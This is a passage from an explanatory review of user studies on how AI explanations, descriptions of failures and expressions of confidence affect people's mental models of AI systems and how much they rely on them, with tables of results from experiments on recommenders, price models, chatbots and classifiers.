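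The more complete explanations listed 15 of the similar listeners instead of 5, and included an overview of the whole process and the recommender's degree of certainty.

| Soundness | Completeness | People | Mental models | Trust in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | Three of the four best scores | Mostly the highest |
| Low | High | 4 | Second-best average | The three lowest ratings |
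| Medium | Medium | 5 | Mostly among the lowest scores | Between the extremes |
| High | Low | 4 | Among the lowest scores | Higher than with low soundness |

The researchers scored each person's mental model by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The best score was 8.4. People with the most complete explanations averaged 5.5 correct mentions of a feature and 4.6 incorrect ones, while everyone else averaged 4.3 correct and 6.3 incorrect. The certainty figures seem to have contributed little, since only two people mentioned them.

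Soundness alone helped much less. People with the soundest song sheets expressed uncertainty or wanted more detail 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 for the others. They kept returning to these complicated sheets and looked at the overview about half as often as people with the simplest sheets.

But very unsound explanations were more mentally demanding, and people distrusted them. One participant couldn't understand why the computer kept giving loudness as the reason and never energy or anything else. The participant was right to be suspicious, because the real recommender did use other features. People in this group also wrongly suspected that their explanations left out important information, so they could tell that something was wrong but couldn't identify the problem.

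Nourani and colleagues tested a program that recognises activities in videos. People who saw explanations that misrepresented the program's reasoning did worse at their task, and agreed with the program less, than people who saw accurate explanations or none.

The evidence that completeness matters more than soundness is weak. Kulesza and colleagues had only four or five people in each group and did not test the differences for statistical significance. Their scoring may also favour complete explanations, because people who receive more facts have more facts to repeat. A more persuasive result is that these people also said fewer false things about the features.

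Even complete explanations left gaps in people's understanding. All participants had a full list of the recommender's inputs, but every one of them at some point assumed it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. People with better mental models were slightly less satisfied with the songs, so there is no sign that understanding the recommender made them enjoy its choices more.

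### When more explanation makes prediction harder

Anderson and colleagues tested two types of explanation in their tank study. A saliency map used colour to show which objects had most affected the AI's calculations. Reward bars showed how many points the AI predicted it would gain or lose from different events, such as destroying an enemy fort, if it attacked a particular target. One group saw the maps, another saw the bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

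The people who saw both types of explanation described the AI better. To find out which type had helped them, the researchers compared everyone who had seen each type with everyone who hadn't. The benefit was clearer for the bars (p = 0.012) than for the maps (p = 0.086).

The bars also exposed a flaw in the AI. It predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training, it had sometimes attacked at random and hit friendly forts, and its predictions still included that risk. Only eight people noticed this flaw, all of whom had seen the bars. The flaw was hard to detect from the AI's moves alone, because it hardly ever attacked its own side.

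However, people who saw the bars reported significantly more mental effort (about half a standard deviation) than those who saw only the maps. The extra information also didn't always help them predict the AI's next move. They had to predict each move before seeing its explanation, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations.

In three of the 14 decisions, the participants who had seen both explanations made the worst predictions and those who had seen neither made the best. In one of these decisions, a participant who had seen no explanations correctly guessed that the AI would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who had seen both considered the AI's own health, which objects were enemies and how healthy each enemy was, then predicted the wrong target.

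The pattern was the opposite for decisions involving enemy tanks. The AI ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy left, but many people expected it to attack a tank that threatened a friendly city. In one such decision, 77% of participants predicted the AI's choice wrongly. In all three decisions with enemy tanks, people who had seen the reward bars predicted better than those who hadn't. The bars showed them that the AI had more to gain from attacking a fort, which they could not have guessed from ordinary military sense.

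Anderson and colleagues picked out these groups of decisions after seeing the results, so both patterns could be partly due to chance. They are still plausible, because an explanation gives people reasons to abandon a simple guess when it is right, and people need something to correct the obvious guess when it is wrong. The researchers suggest letting users ask for explanations when they want them.

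### Seeing how a model calculates a price

An explanation can help people predict a model's output without helping them notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats, and most had help from a model that used a simple formula. Some could see the formula, while others saw only the prices it produced. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two or eight facts about each flat. The researchers chose flats for which both versions gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so that only the presentation differed.

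The shorter formula started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, people who could see it were much better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict. The reported test implies a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. People who could see the longer formula guessed worse than every other group, including people who saw no formula.

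Seeing the short formula didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, even though accepting its prices would have made them more accurate. One test flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it $700,000 above a flat of the same size with one bathroom. Few buyers would pay that much for the two extra bathrooms, so people needed to lower the model's price. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula lowered the price less than those who couldn't.

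| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Corrected the price less (0.19 standard deviations) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Corrected the price less (0.34) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's price first | Corrected the price less (0.37) |
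| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd mix of rooms | No significant difference |

The effect sizes in the table, estimated from the reported test statistics, are small to moderate, but the effect appeared in three separate samples. The three-bathroom flat was invented, so it had no actual sale price. But the first two experiments also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who could see the formula made worse estimates of its sale price.

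Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd mix of rooms because the formula gave them so much to look at. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, because a message pointing out the mix removed the difference. But people may instead have noticed the extra bathrooms and accepted the price because the formula seemed to justify it. A message telling them to take the unusual rooms into account would have weakened that effect too.

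Knowing the formula tells people how much the model adds to the price for a third bathroom, but they need to know something about flats to see that the amount is absurd. Participants in the third experiment had already estimated the price themselves, which may have made them more likely to notice. If so, asking people for their own estimate first would be an easy safeguard, though this experiment differed from the others in several ways.

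### When people want an explanation

People don't always want to know how software reached a result. In *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people in the United States who used search engines daily but had no technical background. The participants wanted explanations mainly for complex or important searches, such as medical ones, and when looking for products they would use or places they would visit in person.

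Users questioned a search engine's choices when it showed irrelevant or inappropriate results, when they didn't recognise a source, or when they doubted that the top results deserved their position. Some struggled to understand what a search explanation was, which may be one reason demand for explanations was limited.

The interviewees found Google's explanations of its results too broad and obvious. Most people already know, for example, that a page in the results contains their search words. The interviewees were more positive about being able to give Google feedback on a result and about Bing's previews of web pages, neither of which explains how the search engine works. They also wanted short explanations that would help them improve a search.

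A search engine might add the word "car" to a search for "jaguar speed" without telling the user. A message showing the added word, with a button to remove it, would explain the results and let the user fix them. The interviews can't show whether this would work, because participants described what they wanted but didn't test it. But Juneja and colleagues cite earlier studies in which telling people more about how search works made them more effective searchers.

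People can sometimes complete a task with help that teaches them little about the system. In *Follow the Successful Herd*, Brachman, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied a program that takes instructions in ordinary language. Seeing examples of what other users had typed helped participants complete tasks but didn't clearly improve their mental models. They often still didn't know how the program handled the structure and order of an instruction. Copying a successful example is a good way to get a similar result, but it doesn't help much when no example fits.

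Information from other users can also be wrong. *Evaluating What Others Say* (Do, Brachman and colleagues, 2024) found that 69% of participants misjudged the accuracy of such information at least once, but the inaccurate information did not significantly change their mental models.

### Reasons and sources in a chatbot's answers

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these reasons affect people's reliance on the answers. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a prepared answer from a fictional LLM called Theta, then gave their own. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources,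 both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation without sources increased people's agreement with Theta's right answers by 11 percentage points and with its wrong answers by about 5. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. With neither, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because Kim and colleagues used only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what people already believed.

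Explanations also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong, and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. People easily overestimate their understanding, so a fluent explanation may satisfy them before they have learned enough to judge the answer.

Whether sources work better alone or with an explanation depends on how often the LLM is right. With Theta, which was right half the time, people got about 53% of the questions right with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If people behaved the same way with an LLM that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both, because there would be more right answers to accept and fewer wrong ones to catch. But someone who accepted every answer from that LLM would get 90%, so people would lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

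Like the Copilot users who left citations unchecked, most participants (189 of 308) didn't click on any links to sources. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The links probably helped, but people who click may also be more careful in general. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate sources, so their study provides little evidence about links that are broken or don't support the answer.

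Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. A visible contradiction is a useful warning, but people still usually accepted the wrong answer. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so part of the difference may come from those particular questions.

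### Does a chatbot's explanation describe how it got the answer?

The explanations in this experiment argued that an answer was correct but didn't necessarily describe how the LLM had produced it. Kim and colleagues wrote the wrong conclusions into their prompts and asked ChatGPT why they were correct. Because the researchers had chosen these conclusions, the reasons ChatGPT gave could not have described how it reached them.

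Many users don't make this distinction. Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from the step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and others from the sources. Three people who knew a lot about LLMs firmly rejected the idea.

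Kim and colleagues cite research showing that LLMs' explanations often don't match the process behind their answers. Users can't see inside the model to check for a mismatch, but they can check whether the explanation's argument is sound. If a chatbot shows six steps of working for a sum, a user can find an arithmetic mistake in step four without knowing whether the chatbot relied on those steps. But the steps aren't evidence of how the chatbot will handle the next problem.

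### Questions that make an answer seem safer

Chatbots increasingly ask users what they want before answering, which can improve the answer but may make people check it less. In *Is That Clear*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one response that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. For example, the assistant might arrange the user's preferred kind of smart lock installation but miss the one-week deadline.

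People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the responses and more often accepted them unchanged, including those that broke a requirement. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have shown the change in their behaviour.

Some of the extra acceptance may have been reasonable, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences. But these people were also more likely to accept a broken requirement in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about than in a part it hadn't. Seeing the assistant respect the preference they had just expressed may have made them less likely to check the requirement beside it.

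## Does knowing where a system fails lead to calibrated trust?

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is useful even to people who know nothing about meteorology. In the same way, people might use an AI better if they knew how often it fails and on what, even if they didn't know how it works.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, proposed that people's trust should match what a system can do. In Ryser and colleagues' summary of this model, overtrust leads people to accept errors, and undertrust leads them to miss out on useful help. But trust can match a system's average reliability and still be misplaced for individual answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing a system's average error rate, which it calls calibration, from knowing which answers are wrong, which it calls discrimination. Adjusting trust to the system's reliability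 in each case requires both.

### Why a general warning isn't enough

Over-reliance and under-reliance are separate errors, so researchers need to calculate them separately:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 are right. A user accepts nearly all the answers, then reads a warning that chatbots make mistakes and becomes more cautious.

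| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 16/20 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Under-reliance | 4/80 = 5% | 20/80 = 25% |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 76 + 4 = 80 | 60 + 8 = 68 |

The warning lowered the user's trust without calibrating it. Before the warning, the user accepted 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Afterwards, the user accepted 75% and 60%. The gap stayed at 15 percentage points, so the user was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and made 12 fewer correct decisions. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would count the warning as a success, because the user accepted fewer wrong answers.

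The warning stopped the user from accepting four wrong answers, but it also led them to reject 16 more right ones. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true of drug doses but probably isn't true of film recommendations.

Reliance can also rise across the board. When an assistant asked clarifying questions first, in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted 76% of correct responses unchanged instead of 61%. They also accepted 52% of the responses that broke a stated requirement, up from 39%. The gap between correct and faulty responses hardly moved, from 22 points to 24. (Zheng and colleagues avoid the word "over-reliance" here, because people could also ask for changes as a matter of taste.)

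### Telling people where an AI fails

More specific information might help people reject an AI's answers when they are wrong. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short descriptions of the kinds of case an AI gets wrong, such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". They recruited 225 people for three tasks. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and the descriptions.

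Everyone judged 30 items. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers that were 95% accurate on 20 ordinary items, 40% accurate on five difficult items and 20% accurate on another five. The descriptions appeared beside the ten difficult items. Both groups with AI help were told that it was 90% accurate overall, but it was 73% accurate on these 30 items.

| Task | Where the AI often failed | Accuracy of people who saw the descriptions |
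|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words, reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher than without AI, but lower than the AI's own |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers, meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Identifying birds | Two species of wren, two species of woodpecker | Higher than without AI, and higher than the AI's own |

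People who had an AI and descriptions were about 14 points more accurate on the reviews than people working alone, and about 8 points more accurate on the birds. But they weren't significantly more accurate overall in any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without descriptions. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the AI and descriptions together improved accuracy in two tasks, but much weaker evidence that the descriptions themselves did.

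The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. The descriptions removed this disadvantage. A warning that the AI confuses two woodpeckers is easy to act on, because it names the alternative and the user can look at the bird again.

The reviews were harder because people are poor judges of fake reviews, and those working alone were right only 56% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. In principle, they could have overridden the AI without reading the review. A review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Yet the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on these items.

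On the satellite images, people were about 90% accurate without help, so they could already catch the AI's errors.

The descriptions made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. Asking only about trust would therefore not have revealed the improvement on the woodpeckers.

### Choosing examples that teach when to rely

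People may learn an AI's weaknesses better by seeing it fail than by reading about them, but it is hard to choose a few examples that teach something general. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) started from a simple theory that people apply each example's lesson to cases that seem similar enough and otherwise follow their old habits.

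Their program uses this theory to choose the examples. It starts with a set of cases for which the researchers know, or can estimate, how often people and the AI go wrong. For each possible example, it calculates how many errors the lesson would prevent, given how widely a learner might apply it. It picks the best example, then repeatedly adds the one that would prevent the most further errors. An example that repeats an earlier lesson therefore scores badly, even if the AI's mistake is striking.

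The researchers tried this with questions about Wikipedia passages and a simulated AI that was always right on some topics, such as music, and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine teaching questions. After each, they learned the correct answer and the AI's answer, saw two contrasting cases, and wrote down a rule in their own words. For each of 15 new questions, they could then either answer it themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. Another 50 people had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding.

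The two groups scored almost the same, 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100, on a measure of how closely an answer's words match the correct answer. The comparison may understate the value of the teaching, since the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers.

Only half of those taught wrote rules that correctly identified the AI's strong and weak topics. They scored 62.8, while the other half scored 53.5. Understanding the lesson may not have caused this difference, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to understand it, and those who worked out the pattern may also have read the passages more carefully. Even people with accurate rules often didn't follow them and gave the AI questions on topics it always got wrong.

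### Rules that a program writes

Because so many people drew the wrong lesson, the next version gave them the rules. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded how people performed alone and when they chose to rely on an AI. A program then searched for groups of similar cases in which people would make fewer errors by relying on the AI more or less than they did.

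An LLM wrote a rule describing each group by comparing 15 cases inside the group with five outside it. In one illustration, the group contains photos of empty highways at night, but the LLM's first description leaves out that they are empty. The program searches for a photo outside the group that fits the description too well and finds a city street full of cars. It also searches for a photo inside the group that fits badly. It gives both to the LLM, which revises the description. After two rounds, the description specifies an "uncongested highway".

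The researchers tested the rules on a task where people had to say whether a blurred road photo contained a traffic light. Each person in the training group tried an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, then read the rule and looked through similar photos. They repeated any lesson they got wrong.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no training | 77.2% |
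| People with the AI, after practice without the written rules | 80.4% |
| People with the AI, after training with the rules | 82.6% |
| People with the AI, no training, but advice beside each photo | 81.4% |

People trained with the rules were 5.4 points more accurate than people who used the AI without training, and no other group improved significantly on the untrained one. With this training, people and the AI together also did better than either alone. However, training with the rules was only 2.2 points better than practice without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 50 people in each group. The rules may have helped, or people may have benefited only from practising with feedback.

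The untrained group did badly even though they also knew something about the AI's weaknesses. Everyone read a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photo, including 62% for photos with one to four traffic lights and 86% for photos with none. But people can't use these figures to decide whether to trust the AI on a blurred photo unless they already know whether it contains a traffic light. A description of failures helps users only if it refers to something they can see before knowing the answer.

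The same training did not improve accuracy when people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5. They were right 75.0% of the time without training and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The LLM was far better at these questions than people working alone (72.9% against 52.8%), and its explanations sometimes already included statements of uncertainty.

### What an LLM "knows" and what people think it knows

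If an LLM expressed doubt at the right moments, users wouldn't have to remember rules. The probabilities an LLM assigns to possible answers could help it do this, because answers with higher probabilities are more likely to be right. But chat interfaces don't usually show these probabilities, so users have to judge from the wording.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared an LLM's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. Participants read the LLM's answer to a question, with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers computed the model's own confidence from its internal probabilities.

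They measured calibration error and discrimination. To find the calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. For example, if someone is 90% sure of ten answers and gets six right, and is 50% sure of ten others and gets five right, the errors are 30 points and 0, for an average of 15. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence ratings give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

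| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They were also overconfident, although the choice of questions probably contributed to this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, which participants had no way of knowing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers of GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2.

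Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In a second experiment, the researchers had the LLMs write explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely.

The researchers then simulated an honest assistant by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. People's calibration and discrimination both improved, though nobody had used such an assistant. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to find a better answer even when they knew the LLM's was doubtful. When they overruled the LLM, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM had been right on 39% of those questions. Outside the experiment, a doubtful user could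 look the answer up.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". All the paper's percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. Steyvers and colleagues point out that the answers in this trivia task didn't come from a real LLM.

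According to Zheng and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that an LLM expressing doubt in the first person can make people rely less on its answers. How much this helps depends on which answers include the doubt, because an LLM that says "I'm not sure" before every answer only gives a general warning.

Current LLMs' confidence only partly distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that the AUC for this distinction is usually between 0.70 and 0.85. It estimates that to reduce errors from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, a model would have to withhold more than half of its right ones. Out of 100 questions, it might answer 37 correctly and 2 incorrectly and decline the other 61. Most leading models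 rarely decline, so users get more answers but have to find the errors themselves. Even an LLM that reported its confidence honestly would sound sure of some wrong answers and unsure of many right ones.

### What people say about their own trust

People often say that they have learned to adjust their trust. Of the LLM users in the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. About half said they checked answers selectively, 38% always and 11% never. Ryser and colleagues interpret these answers as evidence that hallucinations lead people to calibrate their trust instead of abandoning it.

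The survey can't establish this, because it doesn't record which answers were right or which ones people accepted. A person whose trust fell sharply may now trust the system the right amount or far too little. People can also report only the hallucinations they noticed, and someone who relies on gut feeling, as several respondents did, will notice the strange ones but not the plausible ones.

Many respondents adjusted their trust to the stakes rather than to the chatbot's reliability. One trusted it completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. It is sensible to check more when more is at risk, but higher stakes don't make a chatbot less accurate. This respondent may still not know which answers are likely to be wrong.

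People's accounts of their habits may not be accurate either. Some respondents said they always verified an LLM's output but also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically. The survey's example of a hallucination also seems to have lowered some respondents' trust. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 143 of 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. Yet participants accepted about half of the faulty responses unchanged, although the requirements were on the screen beside them.

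### Do the lessons last?

The teaching experiments tested people straight after the lesson, with an AI that failed often. The AI got 8 of 30 answers wrong in the study by Cabrera and colleagues, and 8 of 15 in the Wikipedia test. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day and gets one wrong answer in 100 would meet an error about every ten days, and might not recognise it. They would have little chance to practise the lesson before forgetting it.

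It may also be harder to teach users where a system fails when its errors are rare. Mozannar and colleagues first examined one of the best question-answering models of the time but found only a few small areas in which it tended to fail, which is partly why they built a simulated AI that always got certain topics wrong. Their experiment shows what people can learn when failures follow a clear pattern, which a good real system may not have.

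A rule about when to distrust a system can become harmful as the system improves. Suppose users learn to reject a chatbot's answers about tax when 40 of every 100 are wrong. They lose 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones, which is often worthwhile. If an update reduces the errors to 2 in 100, users who still follow the rule lose 98 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones. The same update might also introduce errors about pensions, which the rule doesn't cover. A low compatibility score would alert developers to these errors, but users would still need to hear about them.

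Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each update, though they didn't test this. Writing the rules automatically would reduce the work, but Mozannar and colleagues' method needs fresh data on the new system's errors, and people would have to repeat the training. Expressions of confidence have an advantage because they appear with each answer, so users don't have to remember anything. They can remain useful after an update as long as the new model still expresses less confidence when it is more likely to be wrong.

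Even people who remember where a system fails have to keep looking for those failures, and understanding the system better doesn't guarantee that they will. In the writing-assistant experiment by Rismani and colleagues, the people who understood the assistant better left more errors in their letters.
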